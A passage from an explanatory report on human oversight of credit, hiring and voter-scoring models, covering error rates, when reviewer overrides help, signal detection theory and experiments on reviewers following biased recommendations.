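# Human oversight and correction of deployed predictive models in finance, employment and politics

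## How predictive models are used and how people oversee them

A predictive model uses data about a person or a market to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Banks, employers and political campaigns use these estimates to decide whom to lend to, whom to interview and whom to contact. Human oversight means that people watch a model in use and step in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer or less severe, so having a person at the screen is not enough to make oversight effective.

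In this report, the deployer is the organisation that uses a model to make decisions, and the vendor is the company that supplies the model. A reviewer is a person who sees the model's output on a single case and may accept or change it. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the model's output.

### Three cases

The credit score is a familiar predictive model in American finance. According to *Weapons of Math Destruction*, an extract in Discover from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's book of that name, Earl Isaac, a mathematician, and Bill Fair, an engineer, devised the formula now known as FICO in the 1950s. It used only information about a borrower's finances, mostly debts and the record of paying bills. Lenders use the score to accept, refuse or price a loan. The Center for Public Integrity's *Debt Deception?* (2011) reports that lenders then generally regarded a score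 above 650 as pretty good and one of 580 as poor. The Fair Isaac company estimated that a gap of 100 points could add more than $40,000 in interest over a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage.

An employer with more applications than its staff can read may buy software that scores each CV for its likely fit with the job and lists the highest scores first. A recruiter then reads down from the top. Fit is a much vaguer target than loan default. The employer also sees the work only of the people it hired, while a lender eventually finds out whether a borrower paid.

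A voter score estimates how likely someone is to turn out or to support a given party. O'Neil gives the example of a "73 percent chance of voting Republican". Campaigns use these scores to choose which doors to knock on and which message to deliver. A mistake usually does the voter little harm, since they may only get an irrelevant leaflet or none. Mistakes matter more when election offices match their registration lists against other records and pass flagged names to officials, who may then question a person's right to vote.

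### Scores, thresholds and errors

A threshold is the cut-off score that triggers an action. A CV-ranking tool has a threshold even if nobody chose one. If a recruiter has time to read only thirty CVs, the thirtieth-highest score is the threshold. A flag is the mark a system puts on a case for refusal, investigation or review.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 500 of them would default. The base rate, the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, is therefore 5%. A model flags 70% of the people who would default and 10% of those who would repay.

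| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 950 | 1,300 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 8,550 | 8,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The 950 good borrowers who were flagged are false positives, and the 150 future defaulters who were not are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 350 out of 1,300, or 27%, so nearly three in four flagged applicants would have repaid.

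The model catches most defaulters and wrongly flags only 10% of good borrowers, but its precision is low because good borrowers outnumber defaulters nineteen to one. If 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants were defaulters, the same model would produce 1,400 correct flags and 800 wrong ones, and precision would rise to 64%. A vendor's precision figure from one lender's customers is therefore of limited use to another lender. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. At the original default rate, the model classifies 89% of applicants correctly, while a rule that flagged nobody would classify 95% correctly.

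The model is still useful to a lender, because a flagged applicant is about sixteen times as likely to default as an unflagged one. How the lender should act on a flag depends on costs. Refusing everyone with a flag avoids 350 defaults and gives up 950 good loans, so it is worthwhile once a default costs more than about 2.7 times the profit on a good loan. A stricter threshold might flag only 40% of defaulters and 3% of the rest. That would reduce wrong flags to 285 and raise precision to 41%, but it would also let 300 defaulters through. Someone at the lender has to choose between these policies, and the 950 applicants who would have repaid have no say in the decision.

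A reviewer who checks only the flagged applications can correct false positives but will never see a false negative. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,300 flagged applications takes about 217 hours and reviewing all 10,000 takes about 1,667, which is why deployers are tempted to review only the flagged ones. Once the lender has refused those 1,300 applicants, it never finds out which 950 of them would have repaid.

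### Why institutions adopt models, and what the critics object to

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's data-protection regulator, the PDPC, lists consistent decisions, more efficient operations, lower costs and new products as the commercial aims a firm might have. Lenders also adopted scoring for its accuracy. O'Neil, who is generally critical of scoring, writes that FICO predicted risk far better than earlier methods and opened credit to millions of new customers.

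Before credit scores, a banker judged applicants himself. He knew their race, whether they went to church, whether a brother had been in trouble with the police, and what their boss said about them on the golf course. Banks routinely shut out minorities and women. A reviewer who overrides a score may therefore be bringing back the same judgement that the score replaced.

In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil (2017) concedes that loan officers and hiring managers used to exclude whole races, and that many people would call even the worst models milder than that. She answers that people learn and change, while an automated system stays the same until engineers change it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a deployer can revise one formula faster than the habits of a thousand loan officers, provided that somebody measures the formula's errors and wants to correct them. Her stronger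 point is that this condition is often not met.

O'Neil calls a harmful model a "weapon of math destruction" and identifies it by three features: opacity, damage and scale. A model is opaque if the people it scores don't know how it works, or even that it exists. It is damaging if it works against their interests. It has scale if it can grow until it sets the terms on which large numbers of people live. A bad rule of thumb does limited harm when one bank uses it, but when every bank uses it, a borrower it misjudges can't get a better decision elsewhere.

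O'Neil's leading case comes from employment. The school district of Washington, D.C. hired a consultancy, Mathematica Policy Research, to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. The estimate made up half of a teacher's evaluation. Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade, had excellent reviews from her principal and from parents, but in 2011 her score pulled her below the threshold and the district dismissed her along with 205 others. O'Neil objects that a class of twenty-five or thirty pupils is far too small a sample for such an estimate. She objects even more strongly that the district got no feedback after a dismissal, so it could not learn whether it had lost a bad teacher or a good one.

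O'Neil excludes FICO scores from this class because lenders can compare them with actual defaults and adjust the formula, borrowers can find out roughly what raises a score, and the law lets borrowers see their credit reports and dispute mistakes. She contrasts FICO with "e-scores", which companies build from postcodes, browsing and purchases to estimate a customer's worth outside those rules. Credit records can still cause harm when they are used for other purposes. When employers screen applicants by credit history, a person who lost a job and fell behind on bills has more trouble finding another job, and their credit record worsens. The book is a polemic based on individual cases and contains no estimate of how common such harms are. Its comparison of FICO with other scores is still useful because the features that set FICO apart are all forms of oversight.

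In *The Black Box Society*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015) argues that finance and internet companies know the details of people's lives, while people know almost nothing about how the companies use that information. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower may never learn exactly how it was calculated. An analytics firm may rate a worker "unreliable" and never tell her. Pasquale describes three ways of keeping information hidden. Real secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password, legal secrecy is a duty not to disclose, and obfuscation is deliberate concealment after secrecy has failed, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages.

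Pasquale doubts that disclosure alone will help, because firms can respond to a transparency rule by obfuscating with more complexity. He suggests that a transaction too complex to explain to outsiders may be too complex to allow. He admits that his reforms would take time and money, since credit raters would have to pay people to spot cases where a damaging record is less credible than the person it damages.

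O'Neil calls credit scores relatively transparent and Pasquale calls them a black box, but they are looking at different things. A borrower can obtain the data that go into the score but not the exact formula. The borrower can therefore challenge a debt that belongs to somebody else, but cannot easily challenge the weight the formula gives to a debt the borrower does owe.

### Where people can intervene

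The usual terms for human oversight describe a person's position relative to a "loop", but authorities use them inconsistently. The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* refer to humans in the loop, on the loop and "in command", while the PDPC treats "on" and "over" the loop as synonyms. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, define "in", "on" and "over" separately, and their division is the most practical for lending, hiring and campaigning. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews the performance of the whole system.

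*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop" by what happens if the person does nothing. A person in the loop must contribute before any decision is issued, and a compulsory signature counts even if it has become routine. A person on the loop can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs by itself. For example, an underwriter is in the loop if a refusal requires their signature, and on the loop if the refusal letter goes out at midnight unless they stop it. When the underwriter is too busy to review every case, refusals are delayed under the first arrangement and sent without review under the second.

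Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where one draws the boundary of the decision, as Baum and Laux point out. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, classes its workflow as human-in-the-loop. A recruiter who uses a CV-ranking tool to pick interviewees is in the loop for the CVs on the first page, but if nobody opens the CV ranked 900th, the ranking alone has determined the outcome for that applicant.

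Oversight "over the loop" covers the threshold, the error rates, retraining and the decision to switch a model off. Baum and Laux place this work under "on the loop" and divide it into periodic review after the fact and limits that people set in advance and later revise. Both apply to the process rather than to individual decisions. If a lender relaxes its threshold in June, an applicant it refused in March remains refused unless someone reopens the file.

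Auditors and regulators oversee models from outside the organizations that deploy them. O'Neil proposes that auditors treat a model as a black box and infer its assumptions from its outputs for different kinds of people. Researchers at Princeton have built software that poses online as rich or poor, male or female, and records how automated systems respond. After the 2012 presidential election, the newsroom ProPublica collected the Obama campaign's targeted messages from members of the public and found that the campaign had sent different groups praise of the president from different celebrities. O'Neil didn't consider this a scandal, but she thought it was worth knowing. Companies prefer to audit themselves, and she suspects that insiders tend to find what they expect.

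Finally, the person affected by a decision can help correct it. She may know something no reviewer does, such as that she paid the debt on her file years ago. To use that knowledge, she has to learn that a score played a part, and someone must have a duty to answer her. Legal rights to human review can create that duty. O'Neil reports that even in American credit, where the right to correct errors is well established, companies often ignore complaints.

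### Presence, detection and consequence

People debating oversight tend to conflate whether a person is present, whether that person can detect an error, and whether anything changes as a result.

Human presence is the easiest part of oversight to show, since an organisation chart is enough. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that writers now use "human in the loop" to suggest safety without examining what the human achieves, much as greenwashing suggests environmental virtue.

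According to Gaube and colleagues, detecting an error requires a reviewer to have the right information, notice the relevant cue and interpret it correctly. An underwriter who sees only a low score and a flag cannot tell the 950 good borrowers from the 350 bad ones. A recent payslip might help, because the model may not have had it. Experiments can test whether reviewers notice errors when given the chance.

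Even frequent overrides do not prove that a reviewer is detecting the model's errors. A reviewer who overturned one flag in five at random would log 260 overrides, clearing 190 good borrowers and 70 future defaulters, and the precision of the remaining flags would still be 27%.

Gaube and colleagues add that oversight is useful only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and if an intervention is feasible in the time available. Without these, overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. When they applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that its two designated overseers might each leave the problem to the other. Bank supervisors ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to force changes.

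Wysocki's dismissal stood even though people were involved throughout and there was a plausible explanation of how her score could have been wrong. O'Neil describes a principal who praised her and district officials who administered the scores. Many of her pupils had come from a school with suspiciously good results the year before, and investigators later found high numbers of erasures on test papers at forty-one schools, including that one. If adults had corrected the answers, her pupils' honest results would have looked like a decline under her teaching. Jason Kamras, the official in charge, agreed that the erasures were "suggestive" and that the numbers for her class might have been wrong, but he judged the evidence inconclusive and said that the district had treated her fairly. Within days of her dismissal, she had a job at a school in northern Virginia.

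## When overruling a model improves the decision

Psychologists were arguing about when to overrule a formula decades before software ranked CVs for recruiters. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared forecasts that clinicians made by weighing the facts about a person in their heads with forecasts from formulas derived from past cases. He reviewed about twenty studies that had tried both methods, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

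Meehl also described a case in which anyone would overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor says he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. The sensible forecast is now that he will stay at home.

The broken-leg example justifies overruling the model because the fact is certain, nearly settles the question, and is missing from the formula. For an underwriter, the equivalent might be proof that the applicant's employer closed yesterday. A low income doesn't qualify, because the model already includes it, and an underwriter who marks the applicant down for it counts it twice. A feeling that the applicant was evasive is harder to classify. It is new information, but nobody knows how much weight to give it, and reviewers who trust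 such feelings will overrule the model too often.

### Errors corrected and good outputs spoiled

Whether a reviewer's overrides help depends on how many errors she corrects and how many good outputs she spoils. Suppose a model produces W wrong outputs and R right ones. The reviewer overrules a share h of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones. If correcting an error is worth v and spoiling a good output costs c, her overrides help when

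h × W × v > f × R × c.

This assumes a yes-or-no decision, so that overruling a wrong output always makes it right. It also leaves out the cost of her time.

Take 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who overrules 60% of the wrong outputs corrects 60 errors, which sounds impressive. If she also overrules 20% of the 900 right ones, she spoils 180, and the total number of errors rises from 100 to 220. At equal costs she breaks even only if she overrules no more than 6.7% of the right outputs, since 60 is 6.7% of 900. The same reviewer does better or worse depending on the model she is checking:

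| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Good outputs spoiled | Errors after review | Highest f at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 190 | 210 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 60 | 180 | 220 | 6.7% |
| 300 | 180 | 140 | 260 | 25.7% |

A reviewer with these habits helps only if the model is wrong more than a quarter of the time. So a reviewer who was useful when a deployer bought its first crude model may do harm after an upgrade, even if she reviews in the same way. She may also get worse at reviewing. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better model gives people less reason to make an effort, and tests the idea on 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 CVs.

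A reviewer who makes many bad overrides can still improve decisions if her corrections are valuable enough. The reviewer who corrects 60 errors and spoils 180 good outputs breaks even if each correction gains three times what each spoiled output loses. Her overrides also help more when she reviews cases the model often gets wrong. In the loan example of the previous section, 950 of the 1,300 flagged applicants would have repaid. If she kept the same rates on those applicants, she would clear 570 good borrowers and 70 future defaulters, and the lender would gain unless a default cost more than about eight times the profit on a good loan.

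Refusals leave no outcome to check, so a deployer can seldom measure h and f directly. Researchers have instead compared results that deployers record, such as profit, late payment and how long new employees stay.

### Private information

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs, similar to call-centre work or data entry. A testing company used an online questionnaire to score each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. They judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

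Workers stayed about 25% longer once a site had adopted the hiring test, but managers still made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made. Among the 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6–7% less time, even when the researchers compared managers at the same site who had similar applicants. Going from an exception rate near the top of the range to one near the bottom would lengthen the average job by about 15%.

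Hoffman and colleagues did not randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test. Their data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. To check for this, they looked only at hiring rounds with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, and the pattern held. They also found that green applicants who were passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired before them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired before them, a difference too small to be sure of. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that overruling the test brought in faster workers.

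This is good evidence that the managers made too many exceptions. It is weaker evidence that they should have made none, because comparing managers who overrule often with those who overrule less often mostly shows the effect of the extra overrides. Hoffman and colleagues also warn against applying the result to more complex jobs. These managers had an interview and a CV to judge from, did not usually supervise the people they hired, and had little chance to find out when they had been wrong.

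A supplier who has sold to the same customer for years knows a lot about that customer. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that sell to businesses on credit. All of them used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts late payment and recommends a credit line for each customer. From the end of November 2018, about half the suppliers, chosen at random, could raise or lower the recommended line with a slider. They were told to use the slider to apply their expertise and private information.

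Over the next two months, the share of customers' current debt that became overdue fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without. The benefit was detectable only for customers that were private companies without social-media accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that personal knowledge helps most where public data are scarce. Their records offer some support, since lenders were more likely to have written comments about customers whose credit differed more from the recommendation.

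The experiment compared more discretion with less, because lenders without the slider could often still depart from the model, though some needed a senior manager's approval. Before the experiment, the amounts lent already differed from the recommended lines by 62% on average. Two months is a short time to judge credit, and a payment up to thirty days late is much less serious than a default. Random assignment still makes this the best evidence among these studies that overrides can improve lending.

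In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to advise on whether to invest in personal loans. The bankers had no more information about each loan than the model did, since both saw the same seven facts. Each banker judged ten loans, first alone and then with the model's risk rating, and had the final say. The bankers' final advice agreed with the model's on 70% of the loans and was right 3 percentage points less often than the model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

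Because either the banker or the model had to be right about each disputed loan, a 3-point loss in accuracy over a 30% rate of disagreement implies that the bankers were right in about 45% of the cases where they overruled the model. They had no relevant facts that the model lacked, and they gained nothing by looking for exceptions. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the advice, but with 27 bankers, the figures are compatible with anything from about 8 points of harm to 2 points of benefit.

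*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a lending company in China approved in 2024. The company used officers alone until 2020 and a model alone from 2021, then brought officers back in mid-2023, partly to reach a wider set of small businesses. The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and then decides.

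The officers' loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan, against an estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's terms. This 9% advantage is uncertain because the estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the model's terms, although the officers approved credit lines about 27% larger than it recommended. The comparison therefore includes the extra interest from lending more but omits any reduction in risk from lending less. The model had also recommended refusing about 61% of these applicants, and for them the researchers had to assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

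Officers' changes lowered the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans. Officers did better when their notes recorded something the model was unlikely to have, such as a son willing to help with repayments or an explanation for a lawsuit. Notes about family support were associated with extra profit of roughly 0.5% of the amount lent. This association doesn't prove that the information caused the gain, but it is consistent with the slider and savings-bank results.

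### Incentives

A reviewer's knowledge helps only if the reviewer wants to use it for the deployer's benefit. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed lending at a large American car-loan company that randomly assigned each of about 2 million applications to either a human underwriter or an automated system. About 140,000 of the applications became loans. The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable, with a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower and interest rates about 0.4 points higher.

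Part of the profit gap between the machine and human underwriters came from how the underwriters competed for loans. The company bid against other lenders for each loan, and it imposed extra conditions on high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. To win these borrowers, an underwriter could make an attractive offer just below that limit. Human underwriters lent to riskier people there, and at lower rates than the machine charged. The machine's profit advantage rose to about 28% for loans just under the limit. It was also larger for complicated cases, which counts against the common view that people should handle the difficult ones.

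The 10.2% does not measure what overrides cost, because nobody in this experiment overruled a model. An underwriter who starts from a model's output and occasionally changes it may do better than one who starts from a blank form. The experiment does show that experienced staff can lose money predictably when their interest in closing a deal differs from the company's interest in getting repaid.

Chen and colleagues found similar pressures on officers who did see a model's output. When an officer and a borrower shared a hometown, the officer's contribution to profit was lower by about 1% of the amount lent. The losses from leniency exceeded any benefit from knowing more about the borrower's character. The company also showed officers' approvals in real time on a large screen in its meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind their colleagues made worse changes.

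In July 2024 the company began to judge officers equally by the number of loans they approved and by the default rate on their loans over the previous twelve months. Notes about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains than before, and hometown ties did less damage, but falling behind colleagues did more. The company separated the officers' department from the one that recruits borrowers at about the same time, so the new targets may not fully explain these changes.

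Some overrides that look like errors serve another aim of the business. For lenders with the slider, payment got worse among customers that several suppliers were competing to serve. These lenders' sales orders also rose by 68% more than those of the other lenders, although Costello and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra orders came from the same customers. A supplier may sensibly accept a late payer who buys a lot. The model predicts only lateness, so someone at the firm has to choose v and c before anyone can judge the overrides.

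### Limits on overrides

Limiting the number of overrides can preserve the benefit of private knowledge while reducing the damage. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting the discretion of managers who make many exceptions, and cite theoretical work by Alexander Frankel showing that a cap on exceptions can be a firm's best policy. The reviewer in the earlier example makes 240 overrides, of which only 60 are right. If a cap of 50 led her to keep the ones she was surest of, and 30 of those were right, errors would fall from 100 to 90 instead of rising to 220. The cap fails if her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy.

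A deployer can also limit how far each override goes. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, Credit2B used a secret formula to set the slider's lowest and highest settings for each customer. The experiment did not test different ranges, so it can't show whether the limits improved the results. In principle, a limit prevents gross errors but also blocks large corrections when the user knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. For example, a supplier who learns that a customer has stopped trading needs to cut its credit to zero, but can't do so if the rule allows at most a 20% reduction.

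It makes more sense to require evidence for large changes than to forbid them. The officers at the Chinese lender had to write down their reasons and any new information from the interview. Loans with the longest notes did better by about 0.4 percentage points of the amount lent. Officers probably write more when they have learned more, so long notes may accompany good overrides without causing them. Either way, a deployer can later compare the reasons with the outcomes to learn which kinds of reason to trust.

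### Showing the model's reasons

Unlike rationing, showing a reviewer why the model produced its output may help her pick the right cases. *The Power of Disagreement* (2026) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and a model judged loan applications together. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they could see the model's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the model alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four arrangements.

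Evaluators gained most from spotting what the paper calls self-contradiction, where the model's stated reasons did not fit together. They might see a high risk rating next to a list of mostly favourable factors. Tian Lu of Arizona State University, who worked on the experiment, explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the model was already very accurate and that a fairly small number of corrections produced the improvement. Seeing the reasons helped evaluators choose which decisions to overrule, without making them disagree much more often. They approved good applicants who would otherwise have been refused, without approving many more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed with the model too often made decisions worse.

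In terms of the condition above, the reasons helped evaluators raise h without raising f. A count of overrides would have shown almost none of this improvement, and setting staff a target for disagreeing with the model would probably have undone it.

Reviewers seem to need other information alongside a model's explanations. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found in an experiment with an Asian microloan company that evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. A reviewer can check an explanation only against facts about the applicant. But she can also drop a correct objection because the explanation is plausible. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved too far towards a model's predictions and performed worse, especially when the predictions came with explanations.

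### Algorithm aversion and the right to adjust

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Overriding a model because of a "broken leg", a decisive fact the model doesn't take into account, is therefore not algorithm aversion. Yang and colleagues list several causes, including that people tolerate mistakes less readily from an algorithm than from a person, as Berkeley Dietvorst and others found. They also list distrust of machines on subjective questions and experts' fear of losing authority. One of the Chinese loan officers told Chen and colleagues that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model."

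Aversion to a model is hard to measure from the outside. Chen and colleagues looked for it in loans to borrowers who also owed money elsewhere, reasoning that the model handles these complicated cases better and that officers should know this. The officers' contribution was about 1.5 percentage points lower on these loans. Chen and colleagues also looked at whether officers asked for documents that the model had already processed. When they did, their contribution was about half a point lower. Both gaps hurt the company, but "aversion" may be the wrong name for them, because an officer who asks to see a business permit may simply be doing the checking that the company hired him to do.

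People accept a model more readily when they can adjust its output. In an experiment that Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, predicted how other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from a person, and they knew that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

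The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were also less likely to change advice that was badly wrong than advice that was nearly right, and when they did change badly wrong advice, they tended to change it by less. Students guessing maths scores from short profiles differ greatly from underwriters who can consult a file and make phone calls, but like the savings-bank staff, they had little private information to add.

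If loan officers would find ways to ignore a model they can't adjust, letting them adjust it may be worthwhile even though some of their adjustments will be harmful. A deployer that could apply the model's output directly doesn't have this problem, and loses accuracy by allowing adjustments.

Customers respond to human involvement too. In the second half of the savings-bank study, 130 customers decided whether to invest in ten loans, with real money at stake for some of them. They followed advice from a banker working with the model 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from the model alone. They followed the joint advice about as often when told it came only from a banker, which suggests that they weren't responding to the idea of two complementary advisers. The effect was strongest for risky loans. Customers earned more by following the advice because it was reasonably good, but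 Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust would lead customers to follow bad advice if the model were unreliable.

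## Whether reviewers notice wrong and discriminatory recommendations

Customers who trust a banker's advice assume that the banker would notice if the model were wrong. As the previous section explained, whether a reviewer's overrides help or harm depends on what share of the wrong outputs she overrules and what share of the right ones. Both shares depend on how well she can tell the two apart and how suspicious she has to be before she overrules an output.

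### The reviewer as a detector

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators who had to tell aircraft from noise, separates these two things. Each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because a correct refusal can look odd and a mistaken one can look ordinary. The reviewer rejects any output that arouses more suspicion than her response threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong outputs arouse and the average for right ones, in standard deviations. The usual version of the theory assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Then

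d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where h and f are again the shares of wrong and right outputs she rejects, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. For the reviewer in the previous section, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of good outputs, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Her d′ is therefore about 1.1. A reviewer who can't tell right from wrong at all has a d′ of zero.

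A manager who learns that this reviewer misses 40% of errors may tell her to be more careful. If she responds by trusting the model less, she may catch 80% of errors but also reject 40% of correct outputs. If she responds by overruling the model only with good reason, she may reject just 5% of correct outputs but catch only 29% of errors. In both cases her threshold changes but her d′ stays at 1.1. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and includes a more sensitive reviewer for comparison.

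| Right outputs rejected | Errors caught, d′ = 1.1 | Errors after review, d′ = 1.1 | Errors caught, d′ = 2 | Errors after review, d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 98 | 37% | 72 |
| 5% | 29% | 116 | 64% | 81 |
| 20% | 60% | 220 | 88% | 192 |
| 40% | 80% | 380 | 96% | 364 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, no threshold makes the first reviewer very useful here. At her best threshold, she would correct about 7 errors and spoil about 5 good outputs. To do better, she needs better evidence or has to use more of the evidence she has. Telling her to be careful helps only if it makes her open the file and the file contains something the model missed.

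In this theory, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can take two forms. A reviewer may look at the evidence but demand too much of it before she objects, which means her threshold is too high. Or she may stop looking, which lowers her sensitivity. Algorithm aversion corresponds to a threshold that is too low. The difference between the two forms of automation bias matters to a deployer because telling staff to trust the model less may correct a high threshold, but it doesn't help someone who cannot recognise an error.

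*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Unfairness is often harder to spot in a single case, because if a model ranks a man above a woman, he may be the better candidate. The evidence of discrimination is a pattern over many cases, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time may never notice.

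### Professionals who knew that the model discriminated

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment in which the researchers told reviewers about the pattern instead of leaving them to discover it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also borrowed 100 units of experimental money, saw it grow to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

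The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would come in the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. A fair model was given to 474 of them and a generic one to 477, while 460 had none. They earned more if the applicants they chose did more sums or repaid more money. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. In one example, a man had two plus signs for gender and a woman had two minus signs.

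Participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Neither model influenced their choices much, so any difference would have been hard to detect. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more with a model than without one, although most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time.

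The models still changed whom participants chose. Without a model, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices equally in all three groups, so neither model changed how much personal prejudice affected the choices.

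Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. It is also hard to call the result a failure to notice, since participants were shown the warning. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and fitting intentions. These professionals had the first three, but their pay rewarded accurate prediction, and the generic models were right about 91–92% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair ones. The researchers calculated these figures without a separate test set, so both may be too high. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer who knows that a model discriminates may still accept its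 recommendation because her employer rewards her for something else.

### Equally qualified candidates

Reviewers seldom get such a clear warning, and the participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* got none. Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed 1,526 hiring decisions that 528 people in the United States made online for a small fee. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other readers had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Names and affiliations, such as the presidency of a Black student union, signalled the candidates' race.

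Participants made their first choice without recommendations and later ones with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, participants without recommendations chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. That figure rose to 90% when the system recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. With moderate bias, participants favoured white candidates at about the same rate as the recommendations did.

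The 90% figure exaggerates the effect on each candidate. The researchers dropped decisions that included the unqualified man, so every remaining choice had two people from one group and one from the other. With white majorities in 90% of these decisions, each white candidate got an interview about 95% of the time and each non-white candidate about 55% of the time, which is still a large gap between equally qualified people.

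Because the CVs were equally good, participants could follow the recommendations without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment can't show whether they would have passed over a clearly better candidate to follow them. Participants also had little chance to detect the bias, since a fair model that picked two of the four candidates at random would choose both white men one time in six.

An exploratory analysis suggests that people resist a bias they recognise. Some participants said the recommendations had not been important to them. When severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, with white men recommended for high-status jobs and non-white men for low-status ones, these participants' choices moved by only 4 percentage points on average. When the bias ran the other way, their choices moved by 49 points. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror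 AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

### Less effort with a better model

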